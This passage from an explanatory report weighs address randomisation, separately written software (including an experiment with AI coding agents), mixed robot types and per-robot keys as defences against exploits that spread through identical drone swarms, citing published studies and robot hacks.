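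An attacker with copies of both models could improve those odds by testing patterns in private. If each pattern that fooled the first model had a 20 per cent chance of fooling the second, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten such patterns would fool both would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. The second model would protect the survey much better if the attacker could not obtain a copy of it.

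In a team that communicates in words, a robot can also spread a false claim without acting on it. When an outsider attacked the warehouse patrol while safety rules were in place, all six robots running GPT-4o accepted, repeated or forwarded the false claim, but they committed only 1.6 of the six possible violations on average. In a mixed team, a robot with the more cautious model could therefore stay in its own zone and still pass the claim to a robot that would act on it.

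## Does randomising each robot's software stop the exploit from transferring?

The mapping company could probably afford only a few versions of its drone software if it paid separate teams to write them. Artificial diversity is cheaper because an automatic tool can turn one program into 100 versions in an afternoon, each with its code and data in different places in memory. An exploit that relies on those places may then work on only one of the 100 drones. But most published attacks on robot fleets don't rely on them, so they would still work on every drone.

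### How a different layout breaks an exploit

Robot makers usually write firmware in C and C++, which give programmers direct control of the hardware. *Chameleon* (2026) explains that these languages have no built-in protection against memory errors, such as writing more data than the reserved space can hold. Suppose the survey drone's radio program reserves room for a list of 100 finished patches but doesn't check the length of the lists it receives. A longer list will overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that includes the address of the code the program is about to run, whoever sent the list can choose what the drone does.

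Attackers used to put their own instructions in the message and make the program run them. Most modern operating systems prevent this by allowing the processor to write to an area of memory or to run code from it, but not both. Attackers now often build their attack from fragments of code already in the program, so they need to know each fragment's address. If all 100 drones load the same program at the same addresses, an attacker can find the fragments on one drone and use the same addresses on the rest.

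A different layout makes those addresses wrong. The overlong list still overwrites memory on the second drone, but the program then jumps to an address that holds something else and usually crashes. Randomisation therefore leaves the flaw in place and disrupts only a later step of the attack.

Small systems often lack this protection. Copies of OSv, a stripped-down operating system for running a single application, had nearly identical memory layouts, which made exploits more repeatable. Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, randomised the locations of the application and its temporary data with only small changes to the system.

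### At the factory, at start-up or in flight

The company could vary the layout when it builds the program, when a drone starts up, or repeatedly during a flight. The choice affects what an attacker can learn from a drone that comes down in the valley.

To randomise the software at build time, the company would use a modified version of the compiler, the tool that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) describes one called Multicompiler, which produces a different version of the program for each random starting number. It can shuffle the program's functions, rearrange its temporary data and insert instructions that do nothing. Someone who recovers a drone can read its layout, but the other 99 drones have different layouts.

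Build-time variety makes maintenance harder. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014) point out in their review *SoK: Automated Software Diversity* that each version needs its own patch. Crash reports also stop matching, so developers can't easily tell whether two drones failed because of the same bug. The company could handle patching by recording each drone's starting number and rebuilding all 100 programs from the corrected source.

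Start-up randomisation avoids most of this. Every drone stores the same file, but its operating system loads the file at random addresses, a technique called address space layout randomisation (ASLR) that most desktop computers use. The company can distribute one program and one patch, and the file on a captured drone doesn't reveal the layout of any drone in flight. However, ordinary ASLR moves large blocks of memory without changing the distances within them, so an overflow that only needs to change the next item in memory may still work.

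Researchers call repeated changes to a running system moving target defence. Designers have to decide what to change, how and when, according to *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019). The paper cites a study that approached 120 security experts about 39 such techniques. The study ranked randomised memory layouts and instruction sets highest for cost and effectiveness, and a network technique lowest, but it judged effectiveness only by the extra work for the attacker.

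A moving target defence for a swarm may not change the software. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Adaptive Defense*, simulated drones that switch leaders, reroute messages and change radio frequencies to resist denial-of-service attacks, which jam a radio link or flood a drone with requests. The method improved the attack mitigation rate by up to 34.6 per cent over earlier methods. But an exploit hidden in an ordinary message between drones would still reach the same program on the receiving drone, whatever frequency carried it.

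### How attackers find the new layout

An attacker may be able to find a random layout by trial and error. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a web server whose operating system chose among 65,536 positions (16 random bits). Each wrong guess crashed the part of the server that handled the request, and the server started a replacement with the same layout. In ten trials, they took control after an average of 216 seconds, with times ranging from 29 to 810 seconds.

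Choosing a new layout after every crash would have helped surprisingly little. If the layout stays fixed, an attacker can cross off each wrong guess, and with n random bits needs on average

(2^n + 1) / 2

guesses. If the layout changes every time, the average is 2^n, which is only about twice as many. Constant re-randomisation therefore adds no more protection than one extra random bit. Adding more bits helps far more, because each one doubles the work:

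| Random bits | Average time to find a fixed layout at the speed of the 2004 attack |
|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 10 days |
| 40 | 115 years |

Shacham and colleagues thought that 20 bits was the practical limit for start-up randomisation on the 32-bit processors of the time. They recommended 64-bit processors, which they expected to have at least 40 bits available for it. *LIPPEN* (2026), which proposes encrypting addresses in memory, gives a lower figure of 19 to 28 bits for ordinary ASLR. At the speed of the 2004 attack, an attacker would need between half an hour and ten days to guess them.

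An attacker may not get that many chances with a drone, because a software crash in flight can destroy it. Suppose the attacker sends one exploit message to each of the 100 drones, each with its own 16-bit layout. The chance of taking over even one is about 0.15 per cent. But almost every message will crash the program that receives it, and if the drones can't fly without that program, the company could still lose the whole swarm. In the beta-factor model, β would fall almost to zero for takeovers but stay close to 1 for crashes.

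Even so, random layouts would be a good defence against a worm, because a crashed drone can't attack its neighbours. If an attacker gained control of one drone with 12 others in range, its malware might crash all 12, but the damage would spread further only if that drone flew within range of others.

The company could keep its drones in the air by separating the radio program from the flight controls and restarting it after each crash, but this would also let the attacker keep guessing. Limiting the number of restarts would stop the guessing but give the attacker an easy way to cut drones off from the swarm. Shacham and colleagues saw the same dilemma for web servers, and doubted that an administrator could react within a few minutes. Larsen and colleagues mention a possible improvement from Crane and others, which is to hide traps in the program where normal operation never reaches them.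 A wrong guess may land on a trap and raise an alarm, which in a swarm could also alert neighbouring drones.

Attackers can often avoid guessing by making the program reveal its layout. With ordinary ASLR, one leaked address may reveal every other address in the same block. Shuffling individual functions forces the attacker to learn more, but Larsen and colleagues describe two attacks that overcame this defence too. Snow and colleagues read a running program's code piece by piece and automatically assembled an exploit to fit it. Bittau and colleagues attacked a web server without a copy of its program, using its crashes to locate the code they needed. In attacks like these, the method of producing the exploit transfers even though the finished exploit doesn't, as with UniBLEed on Unitree's G1 humanoids.

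Randomised versions of a program may also differ less than they seem to. An attacker who collects several can look for code fragments that stayed in the same place in all of them and build an exploit from those. Larsen and colleagues warn that counting the possible layouts therefore overstates the protection. When they wrote their review, few studies had counted these unmoved fragments.

Small processors have fewer addresses where code can be placed. Many microcontrollers, the simple chips that run cheap robots, execute their firmware from fixed addresses, so the company would have to randomise it at build time. A chip with 256 kilobytes of program memory has only 65,536 positions for a four-byte instruction, the same number that Shacham and colleagues searched in minutes. An exploit that needs several functions would be harder to adapt, because the compiler can move each function separately.

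Developers can also switch on a protection that does nothing on a small chip. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025), a study of entries to security competitions for microcontrollers, describes a team that selected a compiler option that protects a table of function addresses on larger computers. The team's firmware was unlikely to contain that table, so the option had no effect, and the compiler gave no warning. The option is unrelated to randomisation, but a drone maker could make the same kind of mistake with ASLR. Comparing the memory layouts of a few finished drones would be a sensible way to check that they differ.

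### A defence designed for swarms

Li and colleagues proposed randomising the layout of a swarm's software to stop one exploit from working on every robot. They also proposed randomising the robots' behaviour to make flaws in the swarm's rules harder to exploit.

To randomise the layout, they added three steps to LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. The first shuffles the program's functions, which moves the code fragments an attacker might reuse. The second shuffles the variables shared across the program and puts gaps between them, so that an overflow reaches different data in each version. The third rearranges the stack, where each function keeps its temporary data and return address. These steps go further than ordinary ASLR because they change distances within the program as well as starting addresses.

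The random behaviour builds on a common way of programming swarms, which gives each robot a set of behaviours and rules for switching between them. A foraging robot, for example, searches for food, picks it up, takes it home and rests. At intervals the designer sets, the robot ignores the rules and chooses a behaviour at random. After a short time, it goes back to what it was doing.

A random move could cause a collision, so the robot first works out where the behaviour would take it. It then applies a social force model, developed for pedestrians, which treats each robot as a particle attracted to its destination and repelled by obstacles and other robots. If the model predicts a collision, the robot chooses again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the check works only for robots that behave normally, and that a malicious drone could mislead it by moving unexpectedly. The intruder drones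 that Jung and colleagues used to disrupt swarms moved in this way.

Li and colleagues measured the cost of the three layout changes by running the PX4 autopilot on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer, with three simulated drones. The flight-path calculation took 1.4 to 4.6 per cent longer, depending on the change. Memory use rose by about 1.6 per cent, and the program itself grew by 6 to 7 per cent. They then tested random behaviour in five simulated missions for ground robots:

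| Mission | Normal time | Time with random behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Flocking | 16.3 s | 19.5 s |
| Foraging | 67.4 s | 69.2 s |
| Gripping | 17.5 s | 21.3 s |
| Eyebot circle | 72.3 s | 94.3 s |
| Eyebot flocking | 36.1 s | 41.6 s |

Missions took between 2 and 30 per cent longer. Foraging slowed least because the robots already wander at random, and the circle mission slowed most because it follows a fixed sequence. The survey drones, which work through a list of patches, might slow by an amount in between. A 30 per cent delay would stretch a 25-minute flight to more than 32 minutes, too long for a drone with a half-hour battery.

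Li and colleagues state that none of these tests included an attack. Their results show that a swarm could tolerate the defence's overhead in many cases, but not that it would stop an exploit from transferring. The random layouts are the more promising part of the defence, because researchers have tested similar changes against real exploits on other computers.

The random behaviour is more doubtful. If a drone spends a tenth of its time on random detours, an intruder can wait for the other nine tenths, when the drone behaves predictably. Randomness also had mixed effects in Jung and colleagues' repairs. Someone would have to repeat their intruder tests on a swarm with Li's defence to find out whether it helps.

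### The Air Force tests

A US Air Force project has tested software diversity against attacks on real vehicles, though not on a swarm. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Trusted and Resilient Mission Operations* (2020) describes the project (TRMO), which a team led by the University of Michigan carried out between 2017 and 2020. The team used one type of ground rover and one type of quadcopter, both running the ArduPilot autopilot.

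TRMO randomised the finished program rather than recompiling it, so owners without the source code can use the technique. Its tool moved about 99 per cent of the program's instructions and could add other protections, such as hidden values that reveal an overflow when they change. A second component monitored the vehicle and its software for unusual behaviour, and a third tried to generate a patch during the mission.

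An outside team supplied the attacks, and the defenders assumed that the team already had every secret key. Of 11 attacks on the rover, the altered program made one harmless and detected three of the other ten. Monitoring detected all ten, and TRMO produced a patch for each in 11.5 minutes on average.

The quadcopter faced 21 attacks, nine of which the defenders had not seen in advance:

| Defence | Quadcopter attacks | Share |
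|---|---|---|
| Altered program detected the attack | 9 | 43% |
| Monitoring detected the attack | 17 | 81% |
| At least one of them detected it | 19 | 90% |
| TRMO produced a working patch | 13 | 62% |

The 43 per cent covers all the changes to the program, so it doesn't show how much the random layout contributed. The layout's effect is clearer in one of the live flights, where the attacker sent a message to make the autopilot jump to a particular piece of code. TRMO had moved that code, so the jump failed. The quadcopter landed, patched itself in just over two minutes and completed its mission.

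In that flight, a new layout defeated an exploit on a real drone, which Li and colleagues could not show. But the flight didn't test transfer, which would have required the outside team to adapt its exploit to one altered quadcopter and then try it unchanged on a second with a different layout. The team also sent prepared attacks, whereas a determined attacker might have looked for a leak first.

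TRMO's tool took 2 minutes 40 seconds on a laptop to alter the rover's autopilot. At that rate, one laptop could prepare 100 programs in about four and a half hours. On standard benchmarks for the type of processor in the quadcopter, the altered programs ran 9 per cent slower on average, but two ran more than 60 per cent slower. The researchers saw no difference in how the vehicles moved. A company with other flight software would still need to measure this, because a late correction can make a drone unstable.

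Larsen and colleagues found that most methods that randomise software before distribution slow it by 1 to 11 per cent. They cite an estimate that developers will not widely adopt a protection that slows software by more than 5 to 10 per cent.

The company would also have to make sure that all 100 programs still fly the drone correctly. The TRMO paper proves mathematically that altered versions of ten small example programs behave like the originals in normal use. It does not attempt the same proof for a complete autopilot, which is far larger.

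### Flaws that randomisation leaves in place

An automatic randomisation tool has to preserve what a program does, or the drone might stop flying properly. As Larsen and colleagues note, this generally prevents the tool from changing the program's algorithms. It also means that the tool copies any mistake in what the programmers told the robot to do. Randomisation can hinder attacks that exploit memory errors, because these errors cause behaviour that the programmers never intended and that depends on the program's layout. Other kinds of flaw work the same way in every version.

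Some attacks don't depend on memory addresses, so randomising a robot's memory layout doesn't stop them. A stolen key remains valid wherever the program stores it. If a server doesn't check who owns a robot, an attacker can exploit that whatever the robot's memory layout. In command injection, a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system, which runs any commands in it. The operating system finds those commands by name, so the attacker doesn't need to know any memory addresses. Someone who exploits a faulty behaviour rule doesn't need them either.

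The published attacks on robots show how much this matters:

| Attack | What it exploited | Effect of a random memory layout |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Shared key and command injection | None |
| UniBLEed | Missing ownership check in the cloud, then a memory error in the robot | None on the first; the second also needed a leaked address |
| DJI Romo and Shark vacuums | Servers that did not restrict users to their own machines | None |
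| Hookii mower | Shared login details and a default password | None |
| Skynet Starter Kit | Flaw in a cloud service | Probably none |
| Intruder drones and false GPS signals | Behaviour rules | None, though random behaviour might help |

Giving every robot its own memory layout would probably not have prevented any of the six fleet attacks. Only UniBLEed used a memory error to take control of the robot, and the G1 already had address randomisation. More thorough randomisation might have made UniBLEed harder to carry out, since it would have required learning more than one address, but Laflamme had three months to work on it.

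The Air Force tests show the same division. In another of the live flights, an attacker tried to download images from the quadcopter by exploiting a server that failed to check permissions properly. The team had already randomised that server's layout, but the monitoring component caught the attack when it detected the server opening files in an unexpected way, before the attacker obtained any. TRMO then fixed the flaw by copying a permission check from elsewhere in the program.

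Six cases are too few to conclude that memory errors are unimportant in robots. Researchers can probably find a shared password or a missing check faster than they can develop a reliable memory exploit, so these cases may over-represent easy flaws. The attacks the outside team prepared for TRMO used many memory errors, such as overflows and the use of data after the program had discarded it. As manufacturers give each robot its own key and add the missing checks, attackers may turn to memory errors more often.

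In the survey swarm, the radio program is the most obvious one to randomise, because it has to read messages from other drones. A memory error there could let malware pass from one drone to the next without a password or a server. Random layouts would make that much harder, but they would not help if all 100 drones accepted the same stolen key, or if the program was designed to obey a command it should refuse.

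## Would separately written software or different robots do better?

Randomising a program's layout leaves its mistakes in every copy. The mapping company could instead pay a second team to write the drone software from scratch, or buy some of its drones from another manufacturer. Both are forms of design diversity, meaning differences that come from separate development, suppliers or hardware. A second team might not repeat the first team's mistakes, such as building in the same shared key, skipping the same check or ranking formation above avoiding obstacles. Design diversity could therefore stop attacks that a new memory layout can't, as long as the teams make different mistakes.

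Engineers first used separately written programs to guard against accidental faults. In N-version programming, N teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. If every drone in the swarm carried three versions and took a vote, an attacker would have to fool two of them, but a method that did so would work on all 100 drones. If the company instead gave each version to a third of the drones, no drone would have a vote to protect it, but an exploit for one version would compromise only about 33 drones.

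### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and produced 241 true-or-false results.

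Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

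| Programs that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Three or more programs failed together in 704 cases. Given how rarely each program failed, there would have been fewer than one such case if the failures had been independent.

About half the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either mistake. They thought some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people go wrong in the same places.

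Separate development still limited the damage. No test input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail. If the survey drones had run these programs in equal numbers, the worst test input would have affected about 30 of the 100, whereas a flaw in a single shared program would have affected them all.

The experiment is good evidence that people who work apart make the same mistakes, but weaker evidence about how often an attacker could exploit them. Coincident failures occurred in 0.13 per cent of random cases, and an attacker could search for one of those cases instead of sending random input, though a wrong angle doesn't give anyone control of a drone.

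### The argument over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the work a casual classroom exercise with inadequate testing, and said a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also pointed to their own study, in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

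Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but not tested whether the programs failed together. In their own programs, faults that looked unrelated had often caused failures on the same input. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving less room for diversity than their own short specification.

Their strongest answer was a repeat of the test by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and reached the same conclusion. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains why the success of backup hardware is a poor guide to software. Hardware parts wear out independently, but software design faults don't necessarily cause independent failures.

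Separate versions can still reduce failures, and neither side showed otherwise. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three programs that voted failed in about 40 cases per million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in about one case per million. An owner who assumed independence would therefore have expected about a fortieth of the failures that occurred.

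Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. A survey company can accept far more risk than an airline, but it would have a similar problem because it couldn't test two programs against every attack someone might invent.

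Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers copy hardware designers, who look for common failures and change their designs to avoid them. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes one version of this, enforced diversity, in which teams must use different algorithms or data structures. The mapping company could require one team to write its radio program in a language that prevents most memory errors. But if that program proved clearly safer, the company would have a good reason to put it on every drone.

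### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 language models, and asked each combination for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
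|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases in which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

The typical AI program was better than the typical student program, but voting helped the AI programs much less. It cut the students' failures to about a seventeenth and the AI programs' failures to a third. This seems to be because many of the AI programs made the same mistake. When they needed the smallest circle around three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The published totals imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases.

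Changing the language or the tool did not reliably help. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two failed on exactly the same cases. A company that ordered a Python version from one AI supplier and a Rust version from another could have received the same mistake twice. Still, 68 per cent of all possible groups of three programs had no failures when they voted, and Ron and colleagues consider the method useful in practice.

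The tests covered one small geometry problem and checked for wrong answers, not security flaws. The earlier finding that AI agents reviewing code miss many of the same vulnerabilities suggests that the problem extends to security. Nobody has yet shown how often an exploit for one AI-written robot program would work on another.

### Products from different suppliers

The company could also use existing software. Competing operating systems, databases and web servers do similar jobs, and Baudry and Monperrus call this natural diversity. According to their survey, Garcia and colleagues compared the security bugs recorded for different operating systems in the US government's vulnerability database and concluded that mixing operating systems helps build systems that can withstand intrusions.

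The survey also cites research that found very few common failures among database and web-server products. One team used such products to detect attacks. It sent 800,000 requests from its campus website to three different servers on three operating systems, looked for disagreements between their responses, and got few false alarms.

These results are more encouraging than those of the 1986 experiment, perhaps because rival products don't start from a single specification. But they concern servers, and a drone maker has fewer suitable products to choose from. Using products that share few flaws also doesn't necessarily make the whole swarm safer, because each additional product adds its own flaws.

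Chen and colleagues examined that trade-off in a simulated office network of 2,003 computers. They could vary the applications, the operating systems and the libraries (shared code that many programs use). Each version of a program had a set chance of containing a vulnerability, and an attacker who broke into one computer tried to spread to the others. Diversity could help, harm or make no difference:

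| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Half the computers move to a second operating system that is twice as likely to be vulnerable | Compromised applications rise from 37 to 45 per cent |
| Ten versions as good as the original, and the attacker's stock of exploits grows with the number of flaws | Almost no change in the final damage |
| Ten versions, each half as likely to be vulnerable as the original, at all three layers | Damage falls by 39 per cent |
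| Ten versions, each twice as likely to be vulnerable as a well-made single version | Damage is 1.5 times as high |

The simulation made the new versions better as well as different, so the 39 per cent improvement does not measure the effect of diversity alone. A single version of the same improved quality might have done about as well against an attacker who could exploit every flaw. In that case, diversity changed how the damage grew. A single new exploit caused a sudden jump in losses when there was one version, but with ten, losses rose gradually as the attacker obtained more exploits, much as the earlier calculation for four drone variants suggested.

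Diversity helped more when the attacker had a limited number of exploits. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker two exploits for each type of software and assumed that a fifth of the versions were vulnerable. Using up to ten versions made little difference, because only about two of the ten were vulnerable and the attacker could exploit both. Security improved with more than ten versions, but the gains slowed after about 60. Few robot owners could pay for even ten separately written autopilots.

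Flaws shared between versions reduce the attacker's work further. If ten vulnerable versions had only five distinct flaws, the attacker would need five exploits instead of ten. These results all come from a model with an invented network and at most one vulnerability per piece of software. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory warn that software diversity is not a complete solution, because nobody can reliably measure how well it works.

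### Different bodies

Mixing different kinds of robot seems a more thorough way to avoid shared weaknesses. Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, review several dozen studies and conclude that mixed swarms are more resilient than uniform ones. They classify the differences between robots by behaviour, hardware and operating environment (air, land or water).

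Most of their evidence is about how well a swarm does its job. In 1,000 simulated searches after a disaster, drones with three different behaviours found more than 90 per cent of survivors within 40 minutes, and uniform designs did not match this. Other studies report faster coverage, better detection of intruders or longer range. These results are good reasons to build a mixed swarm, but they don't show that it would be harder to hack.

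The evidence on breakdowns is more relevant. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research competition held underground, dust blinded cameras but left laser scanners largely unaffected. A winning team of walking, driving and flying robots could keep going where teams that relied on cameras failed. The same variety might help against an attacker who sends false GPS signals, since a robot that navigates by laser scanner doesn't need GPS. But it wouldn't stop an exploit in software that all the robots run.

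The main evidence on deliberate attacks concerns jamming. In one study, drones that had learned to coordinate under simulated jamming had a 40 per cent higher success rate under jamming than drones that used ordinary methods. The improvement came from training, which robots with identical hardware could also receive. Joshi and colleagues list cybersecurity among the problems for future research.

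Their measure of resilience also depends on which failures a researcher chooses to include:

R = (1/|F|) × Σ J_f / J_nom

F is the set of possible failures, J_f is the swarm's performance after failure f, and J_nom is its normal performance. A swarm that keeps 90 per cent of its performance after one kind of failure and 50 per cent after another scores 0.7. If F leaves out software exploits, a swarm can have an excellent score and still lose every robot to a single exploit.

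Joshi and colleagues also warn that losing a specialised robot can remove an entire capability. If two relay aircraft carry all the messages between the survey drones and the ground, an attacker who compromises those two may cut off the other 98. Suppose the survey needs three specialised types and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking each. The survey then has a 27 per cent chance of failing, compared with 10 per cent for a uniform swarm.

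The review's first remedy for losing a robot is to let another take over its role, which is easiest when the robots have the same hardware. Where quick replacement matters, Joshi and colleagues recommend varying the robots' behaviour instead of their hardware. This protects the swarm against losing individual robots, but it also restores much of the uniformity that an attacker could exploit. Their other remedy is to use different types of robot with overlapping abilities. In the underground competition, walking robots with different sensors partly made up for lost flying scouts.

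Robots that look different may also have much in common inside. The ground rover and quadcopter in the Air Force tests both ran the ArduPilot autopilot, and UniPwn affected both Unitree's dogs and its humanoids. Joshi and colleagues list a simulated team of aircraft and underwater vehicles that exchanged data through the same messaging software. Suppose the mapping company replaced its 100 drones with 50 quadcopters, 30 fixed-wing aircraft and 20 boats:

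| Where the flaw is | Robots exposed |
|---|---|
| Quadcopters' motor controller | 50 |
| Autopilot used by both kinds of aircraft | 80 |
| Radio library used by all three types | 100 |
| Cloud account that controls every robot | 100 |

The company would have paid for three kinds of vehicle and could still lose all 100 in either of two ways. It could find such overlaps before buying by asking each supplier for a list of its software components, including those from other companies. Some overlap is unavoidable because the robots have to understand one another's messages. Schneier on Security's *Software Monoculture* makes the same point about computers, which need common standards to communicate. Separate teams could each write their own program to read the robots' messages, but a mistake in the standard would affect every program.

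### The case for one version

A company with a single version has one program to test, configure and patch. With four versions, it has to test each one and check that they fly safely together. That makes ten pairings to check, four between robots running the same version and six between robots running different ones. With ten versions, there would be 55 pairings. A flaw in a shared message format would require a new release of every version, and a delay in any one release would leave part of the swarm exposed.

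Schneier notes that two systems don't cost twice as much to run as one, because some of the expertise overlaps. But he would choose one system secured by experts over two configured by less skilled staff. The mapping company might have one engineer who understands its autopilot thoroughly. If it adopted a second autopilot, that engineer would have to split their time between the two.

The best-developed defence of uniformity came from the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Ken Birman and Schneider wrote the 2008 workshop report on the plan and a 2009 article on the same subject, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*. The report divides attacks into three kinds. Configuration attacks exploit how a system is set up, technology attacks exploit errors in its design or code, and trust attacks exploit the access that one machine grants another.

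Birman and Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead. They believed wrong settings were an overwhelming source of vulnerability, and that experts could prepare one configuration far more carefully than local administrators could prepare thousands. The workshop had no data on how common each kind of attack was, so this part of the case rested on the participants' judgement.

However, the report conceded the main point of the monoculture argument, that identical software is especially vulnerable to technology attacks. Attackers would turn to those once the easier configuration attacks stopped working, so the report called for artificial diversity on top of the common configuration. In mixed office networks, where one weak computer gives access to the rest, the danger comes from trust attacks.

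The published attacks on robots fit this division fairly well. The Hookii mower's server still had a default password, which is a configuration error. The DJI and Shark servers gave each user too much access, which is closer to a failure of trust. One carefully prepared configuration could have prevented all three, and a second model of vacuum on the same server would not have helped. But the same cases show that when a manufacturer gets its one configuration wrong, the mistake can expose every robot that relies on it.

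Identical copies can also help one another. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose in *Application Communities* that copies of one program watch for attacks and warn the rest about any they detect. A warning from one survey drone would be relevant to the other 99 because they all have the same flaw. In a swarm with many versions, most drones would receive warnings about flaws they didn't have.

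### What AI does to the costs

AI has made it cheaper to write extra versions. Ron and colleagues obtained 48 working programs without recruiting any programmers. But they needed a reference program, which gave the right answer to every test, to reject some of the failed attempts and to find the mistakes that remained. The mapping company has no reference program for flying over a flooded valley, so it would have to test each new autopilot in simulators and in the air, where bad weather and crashed drones cost as much as before.

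Attacks now take less effort too. The old argument for separate versions depended on each new exploit taking scarce expert time, which is a much weaker assumption now that AI tools can find flaws in consumer robots and drone autopilots.

Suppose the company replaces all its software every 30 days, and an attacker needs seven days to develop an exploit for each version. Working on one at a time, the attacker can break four versions before they are replaced. If AI cuts the work to one day, the attacker can break 30. An attacker who can afford to run many AI agents at once can break ten versions in about the time it takes to break one, so extra versions raise the attacker's costs but no longer delay the attack much.

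Attackers could also exploit mistakes that language models share. Someone who expected the company to use AI could ask several models to write similar drone software and look for recurring errors. These would be good candidates for an exploit, and the attacker could find them without seeing the company's code. This is still speculation for robots, but the circle mistake in Ron's experiment turned up often enough for the method to look practical.

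The company can use the same tools to search its own software before take-off. In Chen and colleagues' regression on their simulations, the share of vulnerabilities that the attacker could exploit had the largest effect on how many applications were compromised. That favours spending the first part of a security budget on improving one version. A second version becomes worthwhile once the company can test it as thoroughly as the first, and it is most useful in the programs that read messages from outside, where the company could still lose every drone to one undiscovered mistake.

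## What can protect a swarm whose robots stay identical?

If the mapping company keeps one program on all 100 drones, it can still make a break-in harder to repeat, easier to notice and quicker to end. An attacker has to get a drone to accept a message, take control of that drone, mislead the others, and keep control until the company repairs the flaw. Each stage has a defence, but most of these defences assume that the attacker controls only a few robots, which can be false when one exploit works on every drone.

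### A separate key for every robot

If all 100 drones share one key, anyone who takes apart a drone that came down in the valley can pose as any member of the swarm. If each drone has its own key, the thief can pose only as the missing drone, and the company can tell the others to ignore it. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot uses a separate key for each device, whereas Unitree's robots have had credential flaws that affected the whole fleet.

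Giving each robot its own keys takes little memory. In *SEDA*, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues describe a system in which every device has its own signing key and shares a different key with each neighbour. They estimate that a device with g neighbours has to store 20g + 168 bytes, or 408 bytes for a survey drone with 12 neighbours. Even a very cheap chip has room for that, so lack of memory is a poor reason for a swarm to rely on one secret.

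A swarm that does need a group key can change it often. *slimIoT* (2018) describes SCAPI, in which a leader regularly sends new keys to every device. An attacker usually has to switch a device off for a while to tamper with it, so the device misses the new keys and can't rejoin. This would lock out a drone that a thief collected from the valley floor and returned an hour later, but not a drone infected with malware by radio, which would stay on and receive every new key.

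The company can also limit what each key permits. A survey drone has to report its position and its finished patches, but it doesn't need to order other drones to land or to install software on them. *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, recommends authenticating every contact, even between members of the same swarm, to reduce the "blast radius" of an attack. Permissions like these would have let the owners of DJI and Shark vacuums access only their own machines.

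Neither measure stops an exploit for a flaw in the radio program. Malware on a compromised drone can use that drone's genuine key and hide the exploit in a message the drone is allowed to send. For example, an overlong list of finished patches would pass both checks.

Separate keys can also depend on something all the robots share, as when Unitree's cloud service decrypted any G1's key for anyone with an account. In Asokan and colleagues' system, the operator's signing key certifies every device and every approved program. Anyone who stole it could enrol new drones and certify malware as genuine. The operator needs the key only when it prepares drones or releases software, so it can keep the key on a computer that never connects to the swarm.

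### Checking what each robot runs

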